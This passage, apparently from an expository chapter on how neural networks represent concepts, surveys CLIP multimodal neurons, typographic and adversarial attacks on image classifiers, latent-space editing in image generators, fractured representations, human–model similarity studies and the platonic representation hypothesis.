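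A label's vector works like the direction v in a linear probe, but the text network supplies it, so nobody has to collect labelled examples. Radford and colleagues found that, on average, the written label did as well as a probe trained on four labelled pictures per category. A probe trained on the full set of labelled pictures usually beat it by 10 to 25 per cent, so the picture vectors contain information that the label's direction misses. Written labels did poorly at counting objects, recognising traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car.

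### Units for people and themes

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar units in CLIP's picture network (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). They used feature visualisation, looked at the pictures that activated each unit most, and fed in thousands of English words as images of text. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Others respond to emotions, regions of the world, art styles or holidays. The researchers themselves judged a random sample of 50 units from one late layer, and found that 76 per cent had a single clear meaning, 18 per cent had several unrelated ones, and 6 per cent had none they could identify. With so small a sample, the true share of clear units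 could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent.

Researchers studied a CLIP unit for Donald Trump in more detail by sorting about 650 pictures into categories. Of the pictures that drove the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent had to do with Trump. Pictures of people close to him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King and rainbow flags pushed it below zero. The 90 per cent figure covers only the strongest responses, so it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump the unit misses.

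Other units fit their names less well. The one Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron responds most strongly to flags and country names, above all to the word "Ghana", although Ghana is in West Africa. At medium strength, which is much more common, it responds mainly to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that activate it most would have missed this. Some units respond to things that share little except spelling, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. OpenAI also reported a unit that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas.

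CLIP represents most of the people it recognises only as combinations of units, as in any distributed representation, with no unit for each person. Some places also lack their own unit. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no unit for the city and no neat combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that CLIP encoded the information as a direction or in some more complicated shape.

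A few dozen emotion units can also cover a much larger vocabulary by combining. Goh and colleagues worked out which units in the picture network raise the match with sentences such as "I feel bored". Boredom combined the units for relaxed and grumpy, and surprise combined those for celebration and shock. To check these results, they fed in a blank picture for each emotion, artificially raised the most important unit, and confirmed that the match with the emotion word rose. This shows that CLIP uses these units, but the test is fairly easy because only a short calculation lies between them and the output. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports a more demanding test in a different kind of model, where changing such units removed concepts from the captions the model wrote.

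### Written words that change the answer

If a unit responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on something else should activate it too. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a word eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classifying the results with a linear probe on CLIP's vectors. The word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" in 95.4 per cent of cases. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2 per cent, and three dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4 per cent. The text altered only 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels. The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so a random word would probably do worse. Handwriting on a real object can also change the answer.

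The dollar signs work because one unit responds to money in general, including both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Later steps receive the unit's value but not what caused it. CLIP probably learned to read because the text in a picture often helps to identify its caption, and the matching task didn't require it to distinguish a written word from the thing it names. People have a mild version of this problem in the Stroop test, where they slow down and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP takes the same time for every picture and makes very many mistakes on this test.

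### Changes too small to see

Even image classifiers that cannot read can be fooled by changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels to make a chosen wrong label more likely. After one such change, the classifier labeled a school bus an ostrich. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different photographs, so the weakness was not specific to one network's weights.

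Such small changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If someone changes every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.04. This is why a calculated change can alter the network's answer when natural noise of the same size does little harm.

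*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the small changes that fool networks exploit real regularities, so these results don't show that the networks learned nothing sensible. The paper defines a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the small change to each picture that lowers y · f(x) the most. A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training still rewards a network for using it.

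To test this, researchers took small photographs in ten categories and assigned each a new category at random. They altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the photograph as the new category, then relabelled it to match. To a person, most of the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. A fresh network trained on these pictures still classified about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10 per cent. Only the invisible changes connected the pictures to their new labels, so those changes must have contained information that also helps to identify real cats. In a harder version, all the pictures from a given category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on their visible content would misclassify ordinary photographs. The fresh network still got about 44 per cent right.

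The experiment does not cover every such change. In a published response, the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network but from which a second network learned nothing about the category. The first network's mistakes on these images seem to be plain errors. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues' result limits what a catalogue of named units can achieve, because it shows that image classifiers use properties that people cannot see. A network can also leave out a property that any person would mention, as Hinton's family-tree network did.

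### Regions instead of directions

The 2021 work on CLIP mostly named single units. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked instead for patterns across units in DINOv2, an image network that learned from pictures without labels or captions. DINOv2 cuts a picture into 256 patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each, plus five more vectors for the whole picture. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each vector as a sum of at most a handful of entries from a dictionary of 32,000. These sums accounted for over 88 per cent of the variation in the vectors. The entries, which the researchers call concepts, were spread over many units.

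Some of the concepts would be easy to mislabel if they were named by where in a picture they are active, as people often do with image networks. For categories such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three concepts that matter most to a classifier is active everywhere except on the animal. It disappears when the researchers mask the animal, so it is not simply detecting background. They describe its meaning as roughly "the object is here, but not in this patch".

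Many of DINOv2's dictionary entries form tight clusters, and some come in opposite pairs with a cosine near −1, such as the entries for white shirts and black shirts. If DINOv2 simply packed in as many features as possible, the entries should be nearly at right angles to one another. The method may explain part of the clustering, because it required each entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

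Fel and colleagues propose that many concepts are regions rather than directions. Their argument starts from attention, the operation by which a network of this type combines information from different patches. Each of several "heads" takes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The average always lies somewhere between the vectors that went into it. The network then adds the results of all the heads, so a patch's vector has the form

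x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

The vectors aᵢⱼ are archetypes, or extreme examples, and each i labels a group of them. One patch might be near "rabbit" in the animal group, "brown" in the colour group and "fluffy" in the texture group. Unlike a direction, a region has an edge, so steering should work only up to a point. A moderate push brings the vector closer to "rabbit", but a stronger one takes it past every rabbit, into an area where no real picture lies.

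Some measurements are consistent with this. A straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a path that moves from neighbour to neighbour stays inside it. Ten archetypes per picture also reconstruct the patch vectors about as well as the sparse autoencoder does. The researchers say this evidence is compatible with their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns. The mathematical argument also covers only the output of attention, while the vectors in DINOv2's last layer include contributions from other operations.

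## Editing a picture by moving its vector in an image generator

CLIP and DINOv2 turn pictures into vectors. An image generator does the reverse, so researchers can change a vector and see how the picture changes. They can make a generated face smile or turn by adding a suitable direction to its vector, and editing tools for the newest generators use much the same method. These edits often change other features of the picture too. Experiments on very small networks show that a network can produce the right picture but compute it in such a disorganised way that changing the network's weights scrambles the picture.

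### From 100 numbers to a picture

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one generator on pictures of bedrooms and another on pictures of faces. Each generator takes a latent vector z of 100 random numbers. The first layer multiplies z by a table of weights to make many small grids of values. Four more layers enlarge the grids, and the last of these outputs a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, made up of 12,288 numbers.

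Training uses no captions or labels. A second network, the discriminator D, receives real photographs x and generated pictures G(z), and outputs the probability that each is real. Its weights move to raise

log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

while the generator's weights move to lower the second term, which makes its pictures harder to tell from photographs. Researchers call such a pair a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The bedroom generator learned from about 3 million photographs and the face generator from about 350,000.

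To move smoothly from one picture to another, the researcher feeds in vectors along the straight line between their latent vectors:

z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

with t rising from 0 to 1. Blending two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure. Along the line between two latent vectors, every picture looked like a plausible bedroom, and in one sequence a room without a window slowly acquired a giant one. Radford and colleagues took sharp jumps as a possible sign that a generator has memorised its training photographs, and they found none. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because a small change to the input of such a network usually makes a small change to its output. It is more telling that the pictures in between are plausible.

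Moving a vector in a straight line causes fewer problems here than in DINOv2, because the generator's latent vectors are random points in a box, and a straight line between two of those points stays inside the box.

### The smiling man

Radford and colleagues then tried the arithmetic that had turned "king" into "queen". They averaged the latent vectors of three generated pictures for each concept and computed

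y = z(smiling woman) − z(neutral woman) + z(neutral man)

The generator produced a smiling man from y. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) describes another of their sums: a man with glasses, minus a man without glasses, plus a woman without glasses, gave a woman with glasses. The same arithmetic on the pixels gave a noisy overlap because the faces did not line up. *GANspection* (2019) repeated the smile sum on a later generator, PgGAN, and also got a smiling man.

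The generator draws whatever y encodes, so this test doesn't require searching for the nearest existing answer or excluding the starting pictures. But Radford and colleagues chose the examples, judged the results by eye, and reported no success rate.

They found that sums using one picture per concept were unstable, but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a latent vector encodes a whole picture, including hair, pose and lighting, so a − b + c combines the accidental features of three pictures along with the smile. The result may also be unlike any vector used in training. Suppose the program draws each latent number evenly from −1 to 1, and the three pictures are otherwise unrelated. About a third of the numbers in a − b + c then fall outside that range. If a, b and c are each averages of three vectors, many accidental differences cancel. Only about 8 per cent of the numbers then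 fall outside the range, and they are spread about as widely overall as those in an ordinary latent vector.

A direction is more convincing when it also works on pictures that were not used to define it. Radford and colleagues made a "turn" vector from averaged faces looking left and right. When they added it in small steps to the latent vectors of random faces, the heads turned.

They also tried to remove windows from the bedroom generator's pictures. They marked 52 windows by hand in 150 generated pictures and trained a linear probe on one of the generator's last layers to tell windows from other parts of the picture. Then they switched off the 200 grids that had positive weights in the probe. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and often drew doors or similar objects in their place, though picture quality fell. Switching off 200 other grids for comparison would have shown how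 much of this effect was specific to windows.

### Editing directions in newer generators

Newer generators take a written prompt and build the picture in many steps. *DecFlowEdit* (2026) sets out how one common type, the flow model, works. During training, the program mixes a photograph x₀ with a picture of pure noise x₁. A network V receives the mixture xₜ, the time t, which sets the proportion of noise, and the prompt P. Training adjusts it to reduce

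|(x₁ − x₀) − V(xₜ, t | P)|²

so V learns which way the noise lies. To draw a new picture, the program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way.

This gives researchers more places to intervene than a GAN's single latent vector does. *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces "sliders", controls that set how strongly an attribute appears, back to directions in GANs. Some sliders are small learned changes to the generator's weights, and others are directions among the vectors that encode the prompt. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) trains a linear probe to recognise a facial attribute from the vectors that encode a person's identity, then moves those vectors along the probe's direction.

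*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) describes an editing method that needs no training. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The generator's text encoder turns each prompt into vectors. The program averages the vectors for the happy prompts, subtracts the average for the sad ones, and scales the difference to length 1 to get a direction d. To edit a picture, it adds αd to the vectors for the relevant words in the prompt, where α again sets the strength, and runs the generator as usual. For a smile, the relevant word is "man" in "a man", but "sad" in "a sad man". Researchers steer language models with directions found in much the same way. Ekin and Gandelsman report that their method did better than others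 that need no training and about as well as some that do.

If the prompt pairs contrast young women with old men, the age direction also changes gender. In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for age and the second for masculinity. If "young woman" is (−1, −1) and "old man" is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 2), and adding it makes anyone both older and more masculine. If the prompts are instead "young person" at (−1, 0) and "old person" at (1, 0), the difference is (2, 0), and adding it changes only age. Ekin and Gandelsman's balanced prompts produced cleaner edits. But balancing cannot help if the encoder itself places "old" nearer to "man" than to "woman".

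The strength α also has to suit the edit. Too small a value has no visible effect, while too large a one changes other attributes or spoils the picture. Ekin and Gandelsman's program generates the picture at several strengths and measures how much neighbouring versions differ. It adjusts the strengths until the steps look even, then discards versions too far from the original. The strength may need a limit because concepts are regions with edges, as Fel and colleagues proposed for DINOv2, or simply because a later layer can't handle unusual inputs.

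Other methods have similar side effects. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that adding an attribute's raw text vector can turn the person in the picture into someone else. Directions from a sparse autoencoder isolated the attribute better, and one added a smile in the generator FLUX while keeping the person and the scene. *SliderEdit* (2025) notes that some earlier sliders get worse when users combine several edits. *DecFlowEdit* finds that in flow models, edits strong enough to work can also alter the background.

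### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suggest a deeper cause for such side effects. They hypothesise that networks trained by gradient descent towards a fixed goal tend to form "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. In one of their hypothetical examples, the same group of units changes both hair colour and the background foliage. The opposite is a "unified factored representation", in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent things apart.

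To compare the two, they needed networks that do the same thing but learned it differently. They found them in Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture is drawn by a tiny network that takes a pixel's position, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs that pixel's colour. The site showed 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. The program copied their networks with random changes to the weights and occasional new units. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. The site set no target, which is what the researchers mean by open-ended search. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

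For comparison, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a copy random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the skull image at 256 by 256 pixels. The two networks produce skulls that look identical.

Because a pixel's position determines all the inputs, the researchers could also draw each hidden unit's values as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's pictures show irregular patches in all 12 hidden layers, and only its output is symmetric.

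Kumar and colleagues next changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network that draws a skull, changing one weight opens the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swings the stem. In the trained networks, most changes distort the picture and break its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they published the full set online.

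The researchers also tested whether the trained network was just as well organised along directions that don't match single units. Redrawing its layers along the directions in which their values vary most made them look only slightly tidier. When the researchers changed weights in random combinations, the evolved skull still varied sensibly, but the trained one broke up. Networks with a more standard type of unit were fractured too.

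The result shows that even a test on every possible input cannot reveal how a network represents what it draws. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) puts the point generally: two representations can agree in everything one observes and still respond differently to interventions. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a simpler case, the function

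|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A network built this way can multiply the sum by one later weight, k, so changing k changes the slope on both sides at once. A network trained on points between −1 and 1 can fit them just as well, but it usually fails outside that range. Changing its weights also doesn't alter the curve in such an orderly way.

### Follow-up experiments

Most published follow-ups are about what causes the fracture and whether gradient descent can avoid it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the specialised wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it, and some inner units became symmetric. They also took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more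 orderly units. Three standard methods that kept the same number of weights did not make the units more orderly, so the choice of connections matters as well as their number. The researchers score a network by the share of its weights they can disturb while an AI model still recognises the object. A weight that does almost nothing would count towards that share, so the score is a better measure of robustness than of meaningful parts.

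Some of the original researchers changed the training goal instead. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first one's activation vectors, and penalised the first network when its vectors were hard to compress. A network trained to draw a butterfly this way had more symmetric inner units. They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a task on which a small language-model-style network can get its training examples right long before it can solve new ones. With the penalty, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual steps. So gradient descent does not have to produce badly organised networks, though the arithmetic result measures learning speed and does not directly show that the penalty removed a fracture.

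Lehman and Stanley, who were among the original researchers, tested whether organisation affects later learning. They trained networks that draw a skull to open and close its mouth 30 times, using pixels from only one region of the picture. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while networks trained by gradient descent gradually corrupted it. When the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the evolved network's symmetry, that network also badly corrupted the rest of the picture. Most of the targets were made by changing a weight in the evolved network, which might have favoured it. The evolved network also did better on two targets made with an image-editing program, an open mouth and a smaller nose, but not all such targets worked equally well.

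### From one skull to large models

The two skulls in the experiment differ in more than the search method that produced them. The people using Picbreeder knew what faces look like, and they could discard any picture that a random change had spoiled. The trained network had only one finished skull to copy, and nothing in that picture shows that jaws open. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary program, given a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the people had. But that experiment both removed the people and added a target, so it doesn't show which change mattered. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the people with AI models that can judge pictures. Changing weights in the network behind one resulting skull altered the picture fairly smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes.

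Kumar and colleagues accept that either the far more varied training data or the different architectures of large models might reduce the problem. Their evidence from such models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues say it may have unified its arithmetic or may only have covered more cases with separate mechanisms, and by their own argument, correct answers cannot show which.

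The face generator of 2015 is some evidence that varied data helps. It learned by gradient descent from hundreds of thousands of faces, and moving a face's vector in a single direction turned the head, even for faces that weren't used to find that direction. Kumar and colleagues reply that such edits change a network's inputs or activations, whereas they changed its weights, and that these generators still inherit biases from their training pictures. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to encode symmetry only once.

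## Object similarity in networks and in people

The two networks that draw the same skull represent it differently, so identical outputs do not guarantee similar representations. Researchers can compare representations more directly by checking which objects, out of many, each network gives similar vectors. They can include people in the comparison because people can judge how similar two objects are without knowing how their brains encode them. Networks and people largely agree on broad categories such as animals and food, but they agree less on finer differences. How much they agree depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

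### Choosing the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that differs most from the other two, which identifies those two as the most similar pair. The third object provides context for judging how similar the other two are. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

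A program then looks for a short vector x for each object that would explain the choices. It assumes that people pair objects i and j, and reject k, with probability

p = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

Suppose the three numbers in each vector stand for food, drink and furniture, and that tomato is (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 2, 0) and table (0, 0, 2). The program predicts that 79 per cent of people will pair tomato with milk. If wine, which has the same vector as milk, replaces table, the figure drops to 5 per cent, although the vectors for tomato and milk have not changed.

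Training raises the probability of the choices people made. It also rules out negative numbers and penalises large totals, so most of the numbers shrink to zero. Each remaining number measures how much of some property an object has, and people can usually name the property by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

A set of 1,854 everyday objects gives about 1.06 billion possible triplets. In an earlier study, 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of them online, and the program fitted 66 dimensions to their answers. These dimensions predict 64.1 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. People don't always agree, so even a perfect model could predict only about 67.2 per cent, a limit called the noise ceiling.

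Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same questions to two models that are now old. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers. Among choices left out of the fitting, these dimensions predicted 56.7 per cent of ChatGPT's (noise ceiling 65.1) and 63.4 per cent of Gemini's (noise ceiling 73.8). So each model's choices follow a fairly simple structure, but these figures don't show whether people's choices follow the same one.

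Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with people's. Of the 66 in each model, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, while the models had narrower categories such as livestock and headwear. ChatGPT's disadvantage here comes partly from its input, dictionary-style descriptions of objects, which rarely mention colour. But Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap across about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched human ratings less well on features to do with the senses and movement.

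Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs of scenes. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similar each pair of items is in each of two systems and correlates the results. By this measure, ChatGPT's dimensions matched brain activity about 60 per cent as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures rose to about 90 per cent for ChatGPT and nearly 100 per cent for Gemini.

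### Answers and activation vectors

The 66 dimensions summarise the models' answers. Nobody outside the companies could inspect the activation vectors of ChatGPT or Gemini, so Du and colleagues checked their method on two open models. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, but cosines between its activation vectors reached only 0.42. The vectors came from the part of the model that processes pictures, whereas the answers also depended on the later language layers. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

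Measured similarity between objects can also depend on the method. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities based on feature lists, choices among three objects, and ratings of pairs. People's similarities were much the same across methods, but GPT-3's varied.

A program can give an image network the odd-one-out test by finding which two of the three images have the most similar vectors and picking the third. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe a triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the networks pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture. The researchers trained a small add-on to one network using human choices, used the result to label millions of new triplets, and then retrained other networks on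 those labels. The retrained networks matched people's choices more often. They also got better at learning a new category from a single picture, so the original difference in similarities had made them worse at a practical task.

### Robins, penguins and typicality

Categories also have more and less typical members. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and in the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others measured such judgements. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) combined three datasets from this early research, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with vectors from more than 40 language models.

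The researchers first had a program sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, without telling it what the categories were. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). The models' scores averaged about 0.55, using each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights that was trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models 100 times its size.

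Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between an item's vector and its category's, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether people rated items with higher cosines as more typical. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical. BERT reached 0.38, but the input vectors of most models built to generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best had even lower correlations with the typicality ratings.

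This is good evidence that the cosine with the category name poorly predicts how typical people find an item, but weaker evidence that the models lack that information. A cosine combines everything that two vectors encode. A linear probe might still find a direction that runs from atypical birds like penguins to typical ones like robins, even if the vector for "bird" does not lie at the robin end.

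Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They score a way of dividing n items into groups of sizes n₁, n₂, … by

L = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c + D

where D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The other terms give the number of bits that the group tells you about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, that is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Groups computed from the models' vectors had lower, and so better, scores than human categories. However, the sorting program works by reducing D, which gives it an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The result does not test the suggestion that people accept less compact categories in return for more flexible reasoning.

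### The platonic representation hypothesis

Networks may match each other even if they only partly match people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are different shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar representation.

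They offer three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves it fewer options. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to form it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the options further.

Comparing two networks number by number is impossible, because their vectors have different lengths and their units are in no common order. Huh and colleagues compare nearest neighbours instead. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For picture i, let Aᵢ be the k pictures whose vectors are closest to it in a vision network, and let Bᵢ be the pictures belonging to the k captions closest to its own caption in a language model. The alignment is the average overlap:

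s = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

With k = 10, the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA score 0.135, so on average they share between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. These trends are stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the modest scores.

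### How network size and sample size change the result

Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole tables of similarities and gives most weight to the broadest patterns. If vectors have many dimensions and the sample is small, CKA is well above zero even for random, unrelated vectors. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 40-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 960 chances of getting a high score by luck.

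Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They take the score τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed as the new zero:

s′ = max[0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)]

If τ is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of networks, this correction cut the correlation between language ability and CKA alignment from 0.86 to 0.45. When alignment was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the platonic one.

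Even the neighbours are less alike than this suggests. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of a collection of 1,024 pictures, and the nearest picture to a car may show a rather different vehicle because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is very low but still far above chance. In a collection that large, the nearest picture in a vision network might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model might describe a car of the same make. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. When the researchers raised the number of neighbours to 1 per cent of the collection, the score for pictures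 and text also stayed stable.

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pictures. Alignment no longer rose with a model's scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although it still rose to some extent with scores on two of the original language tests. Longer captions improved alignment up to a length of 100 to 250 words, with no further gain up to 500. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language networks was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision networks by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA. The RSA figure was higher within single categories, at 77 to 85 per cent, so the disagreement is not confined to fine detail.

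Researchers are still debating convergence between networks. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations across the whole space still agree between networks after correction. This agreement is generally stronger in larger models, but it weakens as the measure requires distances to match more exactly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

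### What matching similarities can show

A table of similarities leaves out how a network encodes each item. Rotating all of a network's vectors together can change the values of every unit, but it leaves every dot product the same. Two networks can therefore have identical similarities even if no unit in one matches any unit in the other.

Networks and people can agree on which objects are similar for different reasons. Suppose every picture in a test shows either a polar bear on snow or a camel on sand. A network that encodes only the animal and one that encodes only the background will produce the same similarities. A picture of a polar bear in a zoo without snow would distinguish the two networks, so the choice of pictures matters as much as their number.

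Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because two networks can encode the same properties at different scales. Suppose one network encodes an object as (10 × colour, shape) and another as (colour, 10 × shape). An object's nearest neighbours in the first network mostly share its colour, while those in the second mostly share its shape. Yet a linear probe could read both properties from either network.

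None of these measures tests whether a network uses what it encodes. A 2015 experiment that Huh and colleagues describe comes closer. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer, and the combined network still performed well. The later layers could therefore use the other network's representation after a fairly simple conversion.

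### Distinctions without a human name

Even if different networks encode the same distinctions, people may be unable to understand those distinctions. In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Two models might even learn the same one. Researchers could find such a distinction in the activation vectors, predict when it appears and change the output by altering it, but be unable to say what it means.

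Pierucci and colleagues argue that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Finite descriptions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the possible distinctions among vectors in a continuous space cannot, so most of these distinctions have no description. This argument has little bearing on actual networks, which store numbers with limited precision and use only a tiny fraction of the possible distinctions. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle whether trained models use distinctions that people cannot express.

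Common methods are badly suited to finding properties that no one has already thought of. A probe, for example, can't look for them because it needs labels. The closest known example of such a property may be the pixel patterns, invisible to people, that help image classifiers recognise cats. Researchers have shown that these patterns matter but cannot say what they depict.

A missing label is not enough evidence, though. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can see the difference without them. In Du and colleagues' study, 6 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 9 of Gemini's were hard to describe with a single label, but so were 4 of the 66 that came from people's choices.

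## The board position inside Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves

Every list of moves in a board game leads to exactly one position, so researchers can check what a network encodes against a correct answer. No such answer exists when they compare a network's object similarities with people's. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves without receiving a picture or description of the board. Its activation vectors nevertheless encode what is on each of the 64 squares, and changing those vectors changes the moves it predicts. Researchers disagree about whether the network has one coherent model of the game or a large collection of local rules.

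### Learning legal moves from lists

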